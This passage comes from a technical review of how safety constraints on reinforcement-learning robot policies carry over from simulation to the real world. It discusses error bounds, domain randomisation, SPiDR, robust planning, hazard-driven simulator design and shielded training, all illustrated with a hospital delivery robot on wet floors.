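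For fast flight among obstacles, they designed f by hand and gave the policy depth images. They rendered a simulated image for each of two cameras and computed depth from the pair with a stereo-matching algorithm, rather than taking exact distances from the simulator, so that the simulated depth images had errors much like those of the real depth sensor. This keeps more information than removing depth altogether, and the policy can learn how far to trust the depth images. But Loquercio and Scaramuzza acknowledge that abstraction cannot remove every difference between simulator and world. Their example is interaction with other agents, which may be too complex to simulate; for a hospital robot, these agents are the people it must avoid hitting.

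### Separating errors in physics from errors in observation

Mahajan and Zhang (2023), in *Generalization Across Observation Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, prove a bound that covers both kinds of error. They consider a policy that learns in a simulator with approximate rewards, dynamics and observations, and then acts on real observations. A neural network first compresses each observation into a short summary, and the policy chooses an action from this summary. The bound concerns rewards, but the same argument works for costs:

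$$J^{c}_{\text{real}}-J^{c}_{\text{sim}}\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon_c}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_p\,c_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(\bar A+\frac{2\gamma A_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,L\,\varepsilon_f\Big).$$

The left side is the increase in the policy's cost return when it moves from the simulator to the real world. The terms with ε_c and ε_p are the ones derived earlier for a slightly wrong φ, but here ε_c and ε_p are the simulator's largest errors in the immediate costs and in the next-state probabilities.

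The last term is new and comes from the observations. ε_f is the largest distance between the summaries of the simulated and real observations of the same state. L limits how fast the policy's action probabilities can change with the summary, so the observation gap can change them by at most Lε_f. Ā is the average rise in the cost return if the policy chooses one action from the real observation and all later actions from simulated observations. A_max is the largest such change in the cost return, up or down, in any state. It appears because changed actions also lead the robot into states it would not otherwise visit.

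The proof uses an imaginary simulator with approximate physics and exact observations. The difference between this simulator and the real world produces the first two terms, and the difference between it and the actual simulator produces the third. (Mahajan and Zhang state the bound for the absolute difference, which would require an absolute value around Ā. For safety only an increase in cost matters, and there the formula holds as it stands.)

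To see how demanding the last term is, suppose that the simulator's physics and costs are perfect, γ is 0.99, a collision costs 1 and ends the episode, and the observation gap changes the robot's action with probability at most δ at each step. Changing one action can then raise the cost return by at most 1, so neither Ā nor A_max exceeds δ, and the bound is 100(δ + 198δ²). If δ is 0.001, the bound is about 0.12, which exceeds the hospital's limit of 0.1. If δ is 0.0001, the bound is about 0.01, which fits within the margin between a training limit of 0.08 and the hospital's limit. At fifty decisions a second, a δ of 0.0001 means one changed decision in about three minutes of driving.

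Showing the policy less can shrink only the ε_f term. If the policy sees nothing, ε_f is zero and so is the term, but an error in the simulated friction still contributes as much as before through ε_p.

Mahajan and Zhang also assume that two different states never produce the same observation. They consider this realistic for many tasks with rich observations, such as images of an object from different angles. The assumption is false for a camera that cannot distinguish a wet floor from a dry one, and they warn that without it any guarantee may fail.

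Their training method pursues both aims. It renders the same simulated state from two camera angles and trains the network to give both images the same summary. It also trains the network to give different summaries to states that differ in reward or in what happens next. In five simulated walking, running and hopping tasks, this worked better than two other ways of learning a summary. They also tested one walking task at wider camera angles than any in training, and the advantage persisted. The experiments did not measure safety, and a summary built around rewards may fail to distinguish states that differ only in danger. If engineers replaced rewards with costs, the training target would be an approximate form of cost-model irrelevance.

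### How wrong may the robot's perception be?

Engineers can also keep the observations that differ, instead of removing them, and calculate how large an error the system can tolerate. This limit varies from state to state. Suppose the hospital robot starts braking when it perceives a person less than a metre away. At a true distance of two metres, an error of half a metre does no harm. At 77 centimetres, a reading that is 23 centimetres too high keeps the robot at full speed for another fiftieth of a second. It travels three more centimetres, after which it can no longer stop in time on a wet floor.

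Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, turn this idea into a method. They consider a vehicle whose vision network estimates two numbers from each camera image, the distance from the centre of the lane and the angle to it. A conventional controller steers using these estimates. The method has four steps:

1. The engineer states a safety requirement that the vehicle would meet if its perception were perfect, for example that its deviation from the lane never increases.
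2. The engineer divides the vehicle's possible states into cells. In each cell, a linear regression estimates how the network's outputs typically relate to the true values, including any systematic bias.
3. An optimiser finds the smallest departure from this typical output that would make the controller violate the requirement. All estimates closer than that form the allowed set.
4. The engineer runs the real vision network on new images from each cell and counts how often its estimates fall in the allowed set. Hsieh and colleagues call this share the precision.

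If the network's estimates always stayed within the allowed sets, the vehicle would provably meet the requirement. Hsieh and colleagues also checked this guarantee with a program that analyses the controller's actual code. They tested statistically whether the estimates do stay within the sets. With at least 300 images per cell, the true precision is at most 6.2 percentage points below the measured precision, with 90% confidence.

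In the lane-keeping experiment, an electric vehicle drove at 2.8 metres per second on roads with two, four or six lanes, by day and at dawn. The precision exceeded 90% in several cells when the division into cells was finest. Precision was also higher when the images came only from two-lane roads, because the network's estimates varied less.

Precision was lowest around the centre of the lane, even though the vehicle is safest there. This happened because the requirement did not allow the deviation to increase. When the deviation is almost zero, nearly any error in perception increases it, so the allowed set is tiny or empty. Hsieh and colleagues therefore tried a looser requirement, that the deviation stay below a fixed limit. The low scores in the centre disappeared, but they remained where the vehicle was far to one side and badly aligned, and therefore in real danger of leaving the lane.

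The second experiment used a small farm robot that drives between rows of crops. It must stay within 38 centimetres of the centre line and within 30 degrees of the direction of the rows. The images covered three growth stages of corn and two of tobacco. The results were similar to those for the car. Finer cells gave higher precision, and scores were low near the centre and at the limits of safety.

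Both experiments took place in a simulator, so they don't show how either network would perform on real roads or fields. Even 90% precision is modest for a controller that takes ten readings a second, because about one reading a second falls outside the allowed set. Such a reading may not cause an accident, but the proof no longer covers it. Hsieh and colleagues also warn against treating precision as the probability that the vehicle is safe, since the mix of states and lighting in real driving may differ from that in the test images.

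Other researchers have since worked on both the images and the proportions. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) models uncertain images as geometric changes to a view, which resemble many real disturbances more closely than small independent changes to pixels do. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) addresses what happens when a system moves to a new environment. Its method estimates a range for the probability of each perception error in the old environment and calculates the worst-case safety over all these ranges. It then uses data from the new environment to estimate the probability that the error rates there fall within those ranges.

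Peper and colleagues tested this on a simulated task in which an agent must reach a waypoint. In four test sets from the original environment, the estimated probability was between 0.65 and 0.78. In ten environments with a large added bias in perception, the probability was zero, and the agent's success rate fell from 100% to between 2.5% and 50.5%. The comparison left out smaller biases, which were hard to classify, so it shows only that the method detects severe changes. The reported probability is also the median over all states, so it might hardly change if perception went wrong only on a few wet stretches of corridor.

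### Using history to correct a simplified simulator

A simulator can also be too simple to match the world, whatever its parameters. Deng, Li and Hanna (2026) study this case in *Abstract Sim2Real through Approximate Information States*. One of their simulators represents a two-legged robot as a point with a position and a velocity, whereas the real robot's state has 30 dimensions, including its joint angles. A robot standing steadily and one about to topple after a sharp turn can have the same position and velocity, so the simulator treats them as the same state even though they need different actions.

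This merging makes the robot's next movement in the real world appear to depend on the past. For example, a robot that has just turned sharply is more likely to be unsteady, but its current position and velocity don't show this. A correction to the simulator based only on the current position and velocity can at best predict the average of how the robot moves when steady and when unsteady.

The same thing happens with the hospital robot if φ drops wetness. In the earlier example, braking for a fiftieth of a second slowed it less on a wet floor than on a dry one. A policy that stores its last command and the resulting change in speed can therefore infer that the floor is wet without a wetness sensor. But the robot has no such evidence until it brakes, and if it first brakes half a metre from a person, it detects the wet floor too late to stop. It would have to test its brakes earlier, and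 even that would not reveal a puddle further along the corridor.

Deng and colleagues' method, ASTRA, first records the robot acting in the target environment. For each recorded step, it puts the simplified simulator into the corresponding state, applies the same action and records how the simulator's prediction differs from what happened. A recurrent neural network summarizes the history so far and learns to correct these errors. It also learns to predict the reward and its next summary, which encourages it to keep information relevant to the task. The policy trains in the corrected simulator with this summary as its input. Another network learns to produce matching summaries from the real robot's full history, so that the policy can run on the robot.

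The researchers tested ASTRA on a real NAO, a small humanoid robot, with three training runs per method and 20 trials for each. In one task the robot had to walk through a maze without touching the walls, and in the other it had to kick a ball into a goal within 30 seconds:

| Method | Maze | Ball |
|---|---|---|
| Policy from the uncorrected simulator | 27% | 7% |
| Correction from history, trained only to predict the next state | 53% | 37% |
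| ASTRA | 73% | 56% |

In the maze, most of the less successful methods took shorter routes when they succeeded. Deng and colleagues suggest that those policies cut corners too closely, while ASTRA's policy had learned to allow for the robot's imprecise walking. That is a gain in safety as well as success, but more than a quarter of its runs still failed.

In a long simulated maze, a four-legged robot using ASTRA succeeded in 40% of runs. Without the reward prediction, the success rate dropped to 29%, close to the 27% of the method that learned only to predict the next state. Deng and colleagues also tested a simulated humanoid, using simulators with three levels of simplification. The simplest omitted the arms and treated the upper body as a single rigid part. With that simulator, the humanoid fell within 63 time steps under policies that used no correction. All the methods did better when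 the simulator represented the whole body. The researchers acknowledge that history may not be enough if the simulator leaves out too much.

ASTRA maximises reward and has no cost limit. Its network learns to retain information that predicts reward, so it may discard a feature that affects only safety. Training the network to predict cost as well would be a natural extension, but the researchers did not test it. The correction also needs examples of the danger. If the recorded runs never include a wet floor, the network cannot learn how the robot brakes on one. For the ball-kicking task, the researchers collected 200 recordings by letting the robot act at random, which would be unacceptable on a hospital ward.

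## Can training on many varied simulators make up for errors in each?

Engineers who have no recordings of the real robot usually use domain randomisation. They train the policy in thousands of copies of the simulator, each with different values for floor friction, mass and motor strength. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) describes the aim as making the simulators varied enough that the real world falls within their range.

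The method began with images. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) describes how researchers in 2017 trained a network to locate objects using only synthetic pictures with random textures, lighting and camera positions. The network then located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. Others soon applied the idea to physics, varying mass, friction, damping and delays to train a policy that pushed real objects without further training. OpenAI used the approach for a robot hand that handled a Rubik's Cube. But varying the physics wasn't enough for a four-legged robot in 2018. The researchers first had to build a better model of the motors, and then varied only what was still uncertain.

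### Safe on average

With a cost limit added, domain randomisation means solving

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[J_{\xi}(\pi)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[C_{\xi}(\pi)\big]\le d .$$

Here ξ stands for the parameters of one simulator version, and J and C are the policy's expected reward and cost in that version. The cost limit applies to the average over all versions, so a policy can meet it and still exceed the limit in the particular hospital where the robot has to work.

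Averaging over simulator versions therefore has the same problem as averaging over wet and dry floors. A policy that brakes late passes if few enough of the versions have slippery floors. The engineers set this share when they choose the ranges, but their choice doesn't change how dangerous late braking is on a real wet floor.

Besides the problem of averaging, all the versions may be wrong in the same direction. As and colleagues construct an example in which every version is almost right and the trained policy is still unsafe. The agent makes a single choice, then lands either in a harmless state or in one that brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every later step. Suppose the more rewarding option leads to the costly state with probability 0.51 in every version and 0.52 in the real world. With γ = 0.99 and a cost limit of 50.49, the policy exactly meets the limit in simulation, but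 its real cost return is 51.48. This violation is small, and a slightly stricter training limit would have prevented it.

Violations can be much larger in practice. Han and Feng (2026), in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, tested several methods on a Safety Gym navigation task with a cost limit of 10. Policies trained with domain randomisation averaged a cost of 9.63 in training and 35.92 in 64 new simulated environments. For policies trained in a single version of the simulator, the average rose from 9.70 to 29.62, so training on varied simulators didn't make the robot any safer in this task.

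### Planning for the worst version

A stricter approach is to require the policy to meet the limit in every version. The theory of robust decision-making starts from an uncertainty set U, a collection of possible dynamics. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the subject, interprets it as all the transition probabilities that are plausible given, for example, some past data. With a cost limit, this gives a robust CMDP:

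$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in U} J_{P}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{P\in U} C_{P}(\pi)\le d .$$

If the set U contains every floor with a friction coefficient between 0.15 and 0.6, a policy that brakes late fails, no matter how rare slippery floors are. A policy that passes is safe in any real hospital whose dynamics belong to U.

Such problems are hard to solve. As and colleagues note that the dynamics that are worst for reward may differ from those that are worst for cost, so a solver has to track both. To keep the calculation manageable, theorists commonly assume rectangularity, which *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) defines as being able to split U into a separate set for each state. An imaginary opponent can then choose the dynamics in each state independently. For example, the hospital floor could give good grip in every state except those where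 the robot most needs to stop, and the policy would have to allow for that. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) allows more general sets but assumes the worst-case value can be computed.

U can also be too broad. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) warns that very broad randomisation can add scenarios that no policy can solve, making training less stable and the result worse. If the hospital's engineers included sheet ice, for example, the robot might never leave its charging dock. He and Xu describe a compromise, which is to train the policy on the worst fraction of the versions. They find this caution worthwhile when the target is unknown and failure would be serious, and wasteful otherwise.

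### Charging the policy for disagreement

As and colleagues wanted a safety guarantee without having to solve a worst-case problem. Their method, SPiDR, keeps ordinary domain randomisation and adds a penalty to the cost wherever the simulator versions disagree about what will happen next. It rests on this bound:

$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[C_{\xi}(\pi)\big]+\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\big[D_W(P_{\xi},P_{\text{real}})\big].$$

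D_W is the Wasserstein distance, introduced earlier for sensor readings. Here it measures how far, on average, the simulator's next state would have to shift to match the real one. 𝔼 in the last term averages over the versions and the situations the policy encounters in them. L limits how fast the real cost return can change between nearby states. Each step therefore adds an error of at most L times the distance, and the factor γ/(1−γ), which is 99 when γ is 0.99, adds up these errors over the whole run.

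The Wasserstein distance suits robots better than total variation. For the slightly worn tyre mentioned earlier, total variation is at its maximum, but the Wasserstein distance is only 0.001.

If engineers knew D_W, they could add the right penalty to the cost at each step. But measuring it takes data from the real machine, so SPiDR uses a substitute. At every step of training, n simulator versions predict the next state from the same state and action, and the method computes the variance of their predictions for each component of the state. The sum of these variances is v, and the policy trains on the penalised cost

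$$\tilde c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\lambda\,v(s,a),$$

where λ sets the price of disagreement.

Suppose the floor's friction coefficient is 0.15 in half the versions of the hospital simulator and 0.6 in the other half. If the robot brakes at 1.4 metres per second squared, it slows equally on both floors, so the penalty is zero. If it brakes as hard as it can for a fiftieth of a second, it slows from 1.5 to 1.47 metres per second on the slippery floor and to 1.38 on the other, and v is about 0.002. With a large enough λ, the policy learns to brake gently, which means braking early.

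### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee follows from the bound. If the penalty is at least as large as the error term it replaces, the penalised cost in simulation is at least as high as the true cost in the real world. A policy that keeps the penalised cost within the limit therefore keeps the true cost within it too.

Whether λv really is that large is a harder question. As and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

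$$\max_{\xi} D_W(P_{\xi},P_{\text{real}})\;\le\; C_1 v+C_2\,\varepsilon+\sqrt{\frac{C_3}{n}}+\frac{C_4}{n}.$$

The last two terms shrink as the number of versions grows, but the term with ε does not. ε is an assumed bound on how much the real dynamics diverge from the mixture of all versions. It can be finite only if everything the real robot might do has a nonzero probability in at least one version.

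The proof also assumes that the versions' predictions always vary by some minimum amount. This lets a large enough λ cover the remaining terms, but it means the proof doesn't cover the most worrying case, in which all the versions confidently make the same wrong prediction. Nobody can calculate how large λ must be, since that depends on ε and L. There may not even be a finite L, because without noise the cost return can jump. A robot that starts braking just in time has a cost return of 0, while one that starts a millimetre later hits somebody and has a cost return of about 1.

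In their conference presentation, As and colleagues call the disagreement between versions "a good heuristic". This is fair, because the theorem explains why the penalty should help, but evidence that a particular λ is sufficient has to come from experiments.

### SPiDR in simulation and on two robots

As and colleagues first tested SPiDR on six simulated tasks in which the test environment differed from all the training versions. SPiDR met the cost limit in all six, while policies trained with plain domain randomisation, or in a single version, exceeded it every time. Eight versions were enough to compute a useful penalty in the three tasks where the researchers varied the number, and using up to 32 hardly slowed training.

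In one of these tasks, a simulated four-legged robot was trained with varied motor strength but fixed friction, then tested with lower friction, as on a wet floor, and a different body density. SPiDR still kept it within the safety limit. The penalty had made the robot cautious about movements whose outcome depended on motor strength, and this caution also protected it on slippery ground, though the theory doesn't guarantee that it will.

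The next tests used two real machines. One was a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal without hitting tyres in its way, and the cost of a collision grew with the car's kinetic energy on impact. Over five trials per policy, SPiDR stayed within the cost limit, while domain randomisation, which had met the limit in simulation, went far over it. The faster policies from domain randomisation also earned less reward, because they often overshot the goal.

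On the walking robot described at the start, the cost was 1 whenever a joint entered the outermost quarter of its range. SPiDR stayed within the cost limit here too, and completed every trial without falling. RAMU, another robust method, followed its commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest. However, RAMU was trained on a single simulator version, so part of the difference may come from domain randomisation itself.

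Training against a limit lower than the real one didn't keep the race car within the real limit. Policies trained with limits of 7.5 and 0 both broke it, and with a limit of 0, the training algorithm couldn't find a policy that met the limit even in simulation. A lower limit also requires the same extra caution everywhere, whereas SPiDR requires more caution where the simulator versions' predictions differ more.

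As and colleagues recommend starting with a large λ and lowering it on the real robot until the measured cost comes close to the limit. If the starting value is large enough, the first deployment is safe. But the good balance between safety and reward in the real-world results comes partly from these later trials, not from simulation alone.

Han and Feng found SPiDR less reliable. In their navigation task, its average cost rose from 9.95 in training to 11.20 in the new environments, slightly above the limit of 10 but far below domain randomisation's 35.92. With SPiDR, the robot sometimes avoided costs by stopping completely, and on average it earned about half as much reward as with domain randomisation. Han and Feng's own method had an average cost of 8.86 and earned somewhat more reward than SPiDR. Their method infers from recent experience which kind of environment the robot is in, and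 the robot starts cautiously and becomes less cautious as evidence accumulates. Their guarantee assumes that the real environment lies within the randomised range.

### Disturbing the robot's commands

SPiDR needs a simulator with adjustable parameters. Zubia and colleagues instead disturb the robot's actions during training. They build on the guide method, in which a policy trained without a task teaches a student in the target environment. They also prove a theorem for the case where the target environment's dynamics are unknown.

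Let U be the uncertainty set of possible dynamics in the target environment. Suppose that U is bounded, meaning that no two of its members are more than some fixed distance apart, and that the other assumptions of the original transfer theorem hold. Then there is a margin δ such that any policy that is safe under all dynamics within δ of the simulator is also safe, when acting through φ, under every dynamics in U.

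To prove this, Zubia and colleagues let δ be the distance from the simulator to the most distant member of U, after φ has merged the states. Every member of U is then within δ of the simulator, so the original theorem applies. The result is therefore close to a restatement of its premise. To use it, an engineer would have to know δ, which depends on the simulator's distance from a world that nobody has measured yet.

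There may also be no policy that is safe over so large a set, as Zubia and colleagues acknowledge. They don't specify how to measure the distance between dynamics, and the choice matters. If the distance is total variation and the dynamics have no noise, the slightly worn tyre already puts the real world as far from the simulator as possible. Every conceivable dynamics then lies within δ of the simulator, including some in which the robot drives off when its policy tells it to stand still, so no policy is safe in all of them.

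For training, the researchers replace each action by a mixture of the policy's choice and random noise:

$$a=(1-\alpha)\,\pi(s)+\alpha\cdot\text{noise}.$$

A larger α should make the policy safe over a larger set, but a formula connecting α to δ exists only for special cases. The connection can be loose, as in the hospital robot example. If the noise averages zero and α is 0.29, a full-braking command produces on average 71% of the usual deceleration, so the robot needs 27 centimetres to stop on a dry floor instead of 19. On a wet floor it needs 76 centimetres, and α would have to be 0.75 to reproduce that distance on a dry floor.

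Zubia and colleagues tested their guides in three navigation tasks with increasing numbers of obstacles. They changed the robot's mass and friction in eight steps each, from half to one and a half times the value in training, and measured the guide's cost under all 64 combinations. The table shows the cost under the worst combination:

| Noise α | First task (limit 5) | Second task (limit 8) | Third task (limit 25) |
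|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 805.1 | 862.6 | 536.9 |
| 0.06 | 843.2 | 353.3 | 635.0 |
| 0.12 | 873.5 | 842.8 | 89.7 |
| 0.17 | 780.8 | 692.8 | 725.0 |
| 0.23 | 2.3 | 91.3 | 286.2 |
| 0.29 | 3.2 | 95.7 | 859.0 |
| 0.35 | 134.5 | 271.6 | 833.6 |

In the first task, noise of 0.29 appears to reduce the worst-case cost from 805.1 to 3.2. In the third, the worst-case cost rose from 536.9 to 859.0 with the same noise. Only two of these 21 guides stayed within their limit under every combination. Zubia and colleagues also tried an adversary that pushed the robot towards danger, and a bonus for varied actions, but neither method produced a guide that stayed within its limit under every combination.

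The researchers caution that each figure comes from a single batch of guides, so the table cannot show how α affects safety. The costs rise and fall from row to row, which suggests that chance in training has a large effect. They still make the narrower claim that some of these guides are more robust than others, because they measured each finished guide's cost quite accurately.

A robust guide may still be a poor teacher. In the first task, the guide with noise of 0.29 was safe under all 64 combinations. When it taught a student that chose its actions partly at random, the cost of the student's first round of training was about 19% lower on average than without a guide, but 195% higher under the worst combination. With a student that chose its actions deterministically, the same guide reduced the cost by at least 63%. Zubia and colleagues give the extreme example of a guide that does nothing,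 which is safe everywhere but useless as a teacher. If the student had already driven into a hazard, this guide would leave it there while the cost kept rising.

However, the method did work well for one guide under one combination of mass and friction. In the second task, the robot was 50% heavier and had half the friction. A student whose guide was trained on noise of 0.29 was almost completely safe from the first round of training, and began with much higher rewards than a student with an ordinary guide.

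### What no version contains

Both methods can vary an existing simulator's parameters or disturb its commands, but they cannot add a mechanism that the simulator lacks.

This problem arose in a simulated race car experiment by As and colleagues. The training simulator left out the forces between tyres and ground, which the test simulator included. Domain randomisation broke the cost limit even after the researchers widened the range of the throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9. SPiDR stayed within the limit because its penalty for uncertain movements made up for the missing tyre forces in this task, but it would offer no protection where every version of the simulator makes the same wrong prediction. If every version of the hospital simulator had the same dry floor, they would all predict that the robot stops in 19 centimetres. The penalty for braking late would then be zero, and the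 robot would slide into people on wet floors.

Suppose the engineers randomise friction, but the policy cannot observe it. As with the hidden wetness discussed earlier, the policy has to brake the same way on every floor, and a worst-case limit makes it brake early. This is safe only on floors within the randomised range. A patch of spilled oil with a friction coefficient of 0.08 would be outside that range, and the robot would need 1.4 metres to stop on it.

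Early braking works on both kinds of floor, but Han and Feng point out that when the same state requires different safe actions in different environments, a policy that can't tell the environments apart will be unsafe in at least one of them.

A policy with a memory can infer the friction. He and Xu describe a walking robot that adapts in this way within a fraction of a second. But this can go wrong if friction stays constant throughout each simulated delivery, because the policy then learns that a floor that starts dry stays dry. In the hospital, it would brake normally in the first corridor and reach the freshly mopped stretch still acting as if the floor were dry. Han and Feng's method also assumes that the environment stays fixed, and they leave sudden changes, such as from dry to icy pavement, to future work.

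If the simulator includes wetness as a feature the policy can observe, the policy can respond before the robot loses any grip. Randomisation is still useful because the engineers may not know exactly how slippery a wet floor is, and can vary its friction over a plausible range. But friction in the simulator has to fall where the floor is wet. If the engineers vary wetness and friction independently, the policy will learn that wetness is unrelated to braking and will ignore it in the hospital too.

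## How are adequate training and test environments built?

Randomising friction helps a robot on wet floors only if the simulator includes wet floors. Engineers can identify the features a simulator needs by analysing hazards before writing code, by testing the robot in a laboratory before it goes on a hospital ward, or by building the simulator from recordings of the real place. They then have to show that the simulator is good enough.

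### Starting from the hazards

*Using simulation*, the University of York's practical guidance on robots that work alongside people, uses a hazard analysis to determine what the simulator must model. In its example, a workshop operator hands a component to a robot arm for automated welding. The arm is intended to keep people away from dangerous machinery.

The hazard analysis lists the danger that "Individual or Objects enter dangerous areas", which is too vague for a program to detect. The guidance narrows it to one case, an operator close to an active welder. This has two parts, so the simulator must represent at least two things: how far the operator is from the welder, and whether the welder is on. The dangerous situation then becomes a condition that a program can check at every step:

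$$\text{distance(operator, welder)}<1\ \text{m}\quad\text{and}\quad\text{welder active}.$$

In a CMDP, the cost could be 1 whenever this condition holds. The two quantities are therefore a starting point for the ancestor rule. They define when the situation is dangerous but not what causes it, so an engineer would still have to add whatever influences them, such as how fast operators walk and how long the welder takes to switch off.

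The condition ignores any barrier around the welder, so it flags even an operator standing safely behind one. The guidance recommends erring in this direction, so that the condition covers every truly dangerous situation even if it also flags some harmless ones. As with SPiDR's penalised cost, a policy that keeps an overstated cost within the limit also keeps the true cost within it. The condition can therefore leave out the barrier, but the simulator may still need it, because a barrier could block the operator's way out or hide the operator from the robot's camera.

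The simulator also has to run in small enough time steps. The York guidance warns that large steps can miss brief events such as collisions. If the simulator checked for contact only twice a second, a delivery robot moving at 1.5 metres per second would travel 75 centimetres between checks and could clip somebody's heel without receiving a penalty.

The next step is to define the range of operating conditions, which the guidance calls the configuration domain. It lists everything that may vary between deployments, with the acceptable values for each. For the hospital, this might include floor friction, corridor width, lighting and the number of people about. Engineers can't test every combination, since six parameters with ten values each give a million. The guidance suggests using standard methods of experimental design to choose which combinations to run, and then varying the parameters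 found to matter most for safety. Engineers should document the range and watch for departures from it after deployment, because the robot may be unsafe outside it.

A long series of tests without an accident is not enough. If no simulated operator ever walks up to an active welder, the tests provide no evidence of how the system would respond. The University of York guidance therefore also uses the hazard list to choose situations that the tests must include.

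Some causes are too complicated to model. In the York example, an oily part might slip out of the robot's gripper, and predicting when would take an elaborate physics model. The guidance proposes fault injection, in which the simulator drops the part at random moments. This is enough to test whether the arm ever moves so fast that a dropped part becomes a projectile.

The same method would work for testing the delivery robot. Engineers could reduce its wheels' grip at random moments, without modelling water, oil or worn tyres, to find out whether it ever drives too fast to stop. This works less well for training because, as with hidden wetness, the policy can't predict when it will lose grip, so it can only learn to drive slowly everywhere.

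A hazard analysis can also reveal harms that the cost function leaves out, such as motor noise, which a night nurse would probably mention. But the analysis depends on what its participants think of. Under the York guidance, engineers should revise their definitions based on simulation runs, but this helps only with surprises that the simulator can produce.

### Putting a laboratory in between

A robot driving in a real building can encounter things that nobody anticipated. *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu, Ren et al., 2023) therefore adds a laboratory stage between simulation and deployment, much as carmakers use test tracks. The robot first trains in varied simulated rooms, where collisions don't matter. In the laboratory stage, it trains in surroundings much closer to those it will work in, and it should avoid collisions even while learning.

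The robot has two policies. The performance policy pursues the goal, and the backup policy only keeps the robot away from obstacles. The backup policy comes from reachability analysis, which asks whether a system can still avoid failure from its current state. Let g(s) be the negative of the distance to the nearest obstacle, so that g reaches zero at a collision. The backup policy learns a value that satisfies

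$$Q_b(o_t,a_t)=(1-\gamma)\,g(s_t)+\gamma\max\Big\{g(s_t),\ \min_{a'}Q_b(o_{t+1},a')\Big\},$$

where o is what the robot observes. When γ is small, the value reflects only the present distance. As γ approaches 1, it becomes the closest the robot will come to an obstacle if it takes action a now and the safest possible actions afterwards. Hsu and colleagues start with γ at 0.8 and gradually raise it.

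This value depends only on the worst moment, whereas a cost return adds up costs over time. It also changes smoothly as the robot approaches an obstacle, so the backup policy can learn from near misses. A cost of 1 per collision provides no signal until the robot hits something.

*Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* connects the two policies with a shield. The performance policy proposes an action, and the backup policy takes over only if Q_b for that action exceeds a threshold. With distances in metres, a threshold of −0.1 means that the backup policy takes over when Q_b predicts that the robot will come within 10 centimetres of an obstacle.

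The training environment limits how well the shield works. Suppose the delivery robot is 60 centimetres from a person and moving at 1.5 metres per second. On a dry floor, full braking stops it with 41 centimetres to spare, so the true value is about −0.41 and the shield correctly does not intervene. On a wet floor, the robot needs 76 centimetres to stop, so a collision is already unavoidable. A backup policy trained only on dry floors and unable to recognise a wet one will predict −0.41 in both cases.

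#### A guarantee from a sample of rooms

The laboratory stage also produces a guarantee, for which Hsu and colleagues need a distribution of policies. To create one, they give the performance policy a list of random numbers that stays fixed for an episode. In the first stage, they reward the policy for behaving recognisably differently with different numbers. For example, one list may lead the robot to the left of a table and another to the right. Training in the laboratory leaves the networks unchanged and only shifts the distribution of random numbers towards those that work well.

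Let P₀ be the distribution before the laboratory stage and P the distribution after it. Let N be the number of laboratory rooms. For any score between 0 and 1, such as the share of runs without a collision, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

$$R_{\text{new rooms}}(P)\;\ge\;R_{\text{lab}}(P)-\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0)+\ln(2\sqrt N/\delta)}{2N}} .$$

The first term on the right is the average score in the laboratory rooms. KL measures how far training has moved the distribution over policies, so the deduction grows if the policies adapt heavily to the particular rooms in the sample. This is a PAC-Bayes bound, a standard type of result in learning theory. It assumes only that the laboratory rooms and the later ones are independent draws from the same distribution, so it can be used without describing how rooms vary.

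Keeping the deduction small requires many rooms. With 99% confidence and no adaptation, the deduction is 6.6 percentage points for 1,000 rooms and 19.5 points for 100. Hsu and colleagues use a slightly tighter version, but they also say that a useful guarantee requires at least a few hundred rooms.

#### What happened on the real robot

The most demanding tests used rooms with realistic layouts and furniture, including 1,000 rooms in the laboratory stage. The researchers then put the policies on a four-legged robot with a camera and ran each method 30 times, with three runs in each of ten places in a university building. The table shows the share of runs without a collision. The method without a shield trains a similar distribution of policies for the task alone. The third method, SQRL, has a safety check that learns only from actual collisions.

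| Method | Guaranteed minimum | New simulated rooms | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| With shield | 70.8% | 79.4% | 86.7% |
| Without shield | 30.4% | 36.7% | 43.3% |
| SQRL | – | 71.3% | 66.7% |

The shielded robot collided in 4 of 30 real runs, which is compatible with a true safety rate from about 69% to 96%. The runs therefore fit the guarantee of 70.8% but do not confirm it, so Hsu and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they conclude that the runs validate the guarantee. The advantage over the method without a shield is large enough to be convincing. Even if the guarantee is correct, it allows collisions in almost three runs out of ten, far more than the hospital's limit would.

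The two training stages reduced different kinds of failure. In three simpler simulated settings, leaving out the first stage increased collisions during laboratory training by 11% to 65%, and leaving out the laboratory stage increased the share of failed runs after deployment by 8% to 16%. Compared with earlier safe-learning methods, the full method reduced violations during laboratory training by 4% to 77%, depending on the setting.

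The robot's success rate depended on the shield's threshold. In the realistic rooms, the robot safely reached its goal in 67.8% of runs with a threshold of −0.05, 78.6% with −0.10 and 76.2% with −0.15. Too much caution lowered the success rate because the backup policy sometimes steered the robot away from one obstacle and into a tight corner. In one real room, the backup policy kept turning the robot away from the middle of the floor, and the robot failed to reach the goal in all three runs.

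The "laboratory" in these experiments was itself a simulator, with realistic furniture and a model of the robot's movements fitted to the real machine. Hsu and colleagues explain that a university group can't furnish hundreds of real rooms, and they suggest that companies with large test sites could. A simulated laboratory contains only what its builders put in, so it can lack friction, glare or sensor delay that a physical one would include even if nobody had listed them.

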